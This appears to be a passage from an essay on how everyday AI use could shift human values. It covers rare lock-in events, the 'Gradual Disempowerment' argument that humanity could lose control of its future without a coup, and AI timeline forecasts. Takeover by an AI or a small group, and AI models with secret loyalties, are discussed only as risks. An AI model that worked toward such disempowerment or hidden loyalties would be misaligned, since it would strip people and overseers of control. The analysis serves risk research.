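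It is less clear that drift matters if a small group takes control. Its members would have used feeds and chatbots like everyone else, and people who work at AI companies probably use them more than most. But the values of a few ambitious people may differ a lot from the average, so we could infer little about what they would impose from a shift of 0.1 SD in the population.

Everyday use could also change the probability of a rare event. If feeds made people more willing to accept a leader who ignores the courts, a coup would be more likely to succeed. In the example above, raising *p* from 5 to 6 percent would add as much to the lasting change as a drift of 0.1 with a 10 percent chance of persisting. The closest experiment, by Piccardi and colleagues, found only small changes in how warmly people felt about the other party, which is very different from support for a coup.

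If drift determines which values a later event locks in, it makes little sense to ask which had more influence, because both were necessary. We can still compare how much good it would do to work on each.

### A catastrophe without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that slow change could itself be catastrophic, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small steps, without a coup or an AI that sets out to take over.

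The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its songs and ideas. This dependence lets people put pressure on institutions by striking, voting, emigrating or losing interest. If AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers and often listens to them less.

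Losses in one area can then make further losses harder to resist in another. A company that earns its profits without human staff can lobby against rules that would protect jobs. Voters who get their news and entertainment from AI may come to see the change as natural. A country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that does not. At each step, handing over a little more control looks sensible to the people deciding.

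If this is right, *d* grows from 0.1 as human influence shrinks, and *q* grows too, because people lose the means to reverse the change. The slow process could end as far from present values as a coup would, and people might be unable to identify when it happened.

The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how likely the outcome is. People also have time to react to a slow process. They could tax AI companies, reserve some decisions for humans, or share out ownership so that everyone has an income even without a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who did this alone would lose out to competitors. Countries have sometimes overcome that kind of pressure. For example, they agreed to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But those chemicals had cheap substitutes, whereas giving up AI workers might be very expensive.

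The argument is also only partly about everyday use. Replacing a ministry's staff with AI is a decision about power, and it could matter far more than the advice the ministry's former employees get from a chatbot. The everyday part is the habit of deferring to AI. People who hand their value judgments to a chatbot, as some did in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, may be less inclined to object when an institution does the same. Qiu and colleagues simulated another slow route to lock-in, in which people and a shared AI keep confirming each other's views.

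### How soon powerful AI arrives

All these arguments depend on when AI becomes powerful enough to fix values in place, and forecasters disagree about this by more than a decade. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

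The sooner such AI arrives, the less time everyday use has to change people's values beforehand. How much this matters again depends on how quickly those changes fade. The table assumes that a person starts using AI now and gets the same push every week.

| Fraction surviving each week (*r*) | Share of the eventual shift reached after one year | Share reached after 13 years, around 2040 |
|---|---|---|
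| 0.81 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.96 | 88% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 5% | 49% |

If shifts in values fade as quickly as shifts in opinion did in the experiments, everyday use has most of its effect within a year, and the arrival date of powerful AI hardly affects *d*. The date does matter if the shifts fade very slowly, or if AI mainly influences people who grow up with it. A child who was 10 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will be 15 at the end of 2027 and 28 in 2040, old enough to vote, teach and run for office. Under the faster forecast, all the adults in charge when AI becomes that powerful would have formed their values before chatbots existed.

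The date also affects *p* in the near future. Suppose AI that surpasses top experts has a 10 percent chance of leading to a lock-in by a small group. The AI Futures Project's range then implies a risk of 3.5 to 6.5 percent from AI that arrives before 2028, and Erdil's figure implies about 2 percent from AI that arrives before 2029. With *d* at 0.1 and *D* at 1, *q* would have to exceed 35 to 65 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts describe slightly different things.

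A later date for full automation would mostly postpone the risk of a lock-in. Erdil estimates an even chance of full automation by 2040, and the risk by then could be as high as the faster forecast implies for 2027. But people would have more time to reduce the risk, for example by learning to detect secret loyalties in AI models or by passing laws on who may control military AI. Researchers would also have time to follow daily AI users for ten years and find out whether their values change.

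The faster forecast leaves little time for either. The EU's rules for systems meant to influence votes will take effect on 2 December 2027, four weeks before the end of the period in which the AI Futures Project thinks AI may surpass top experts at almost everything. Everyday use would probably change just as abruptly, because companies would put the same systems into search engines and writing assistants. The experiments on persuasion and advice tested much weaker models, so their estimates of *d* might no longer apply.
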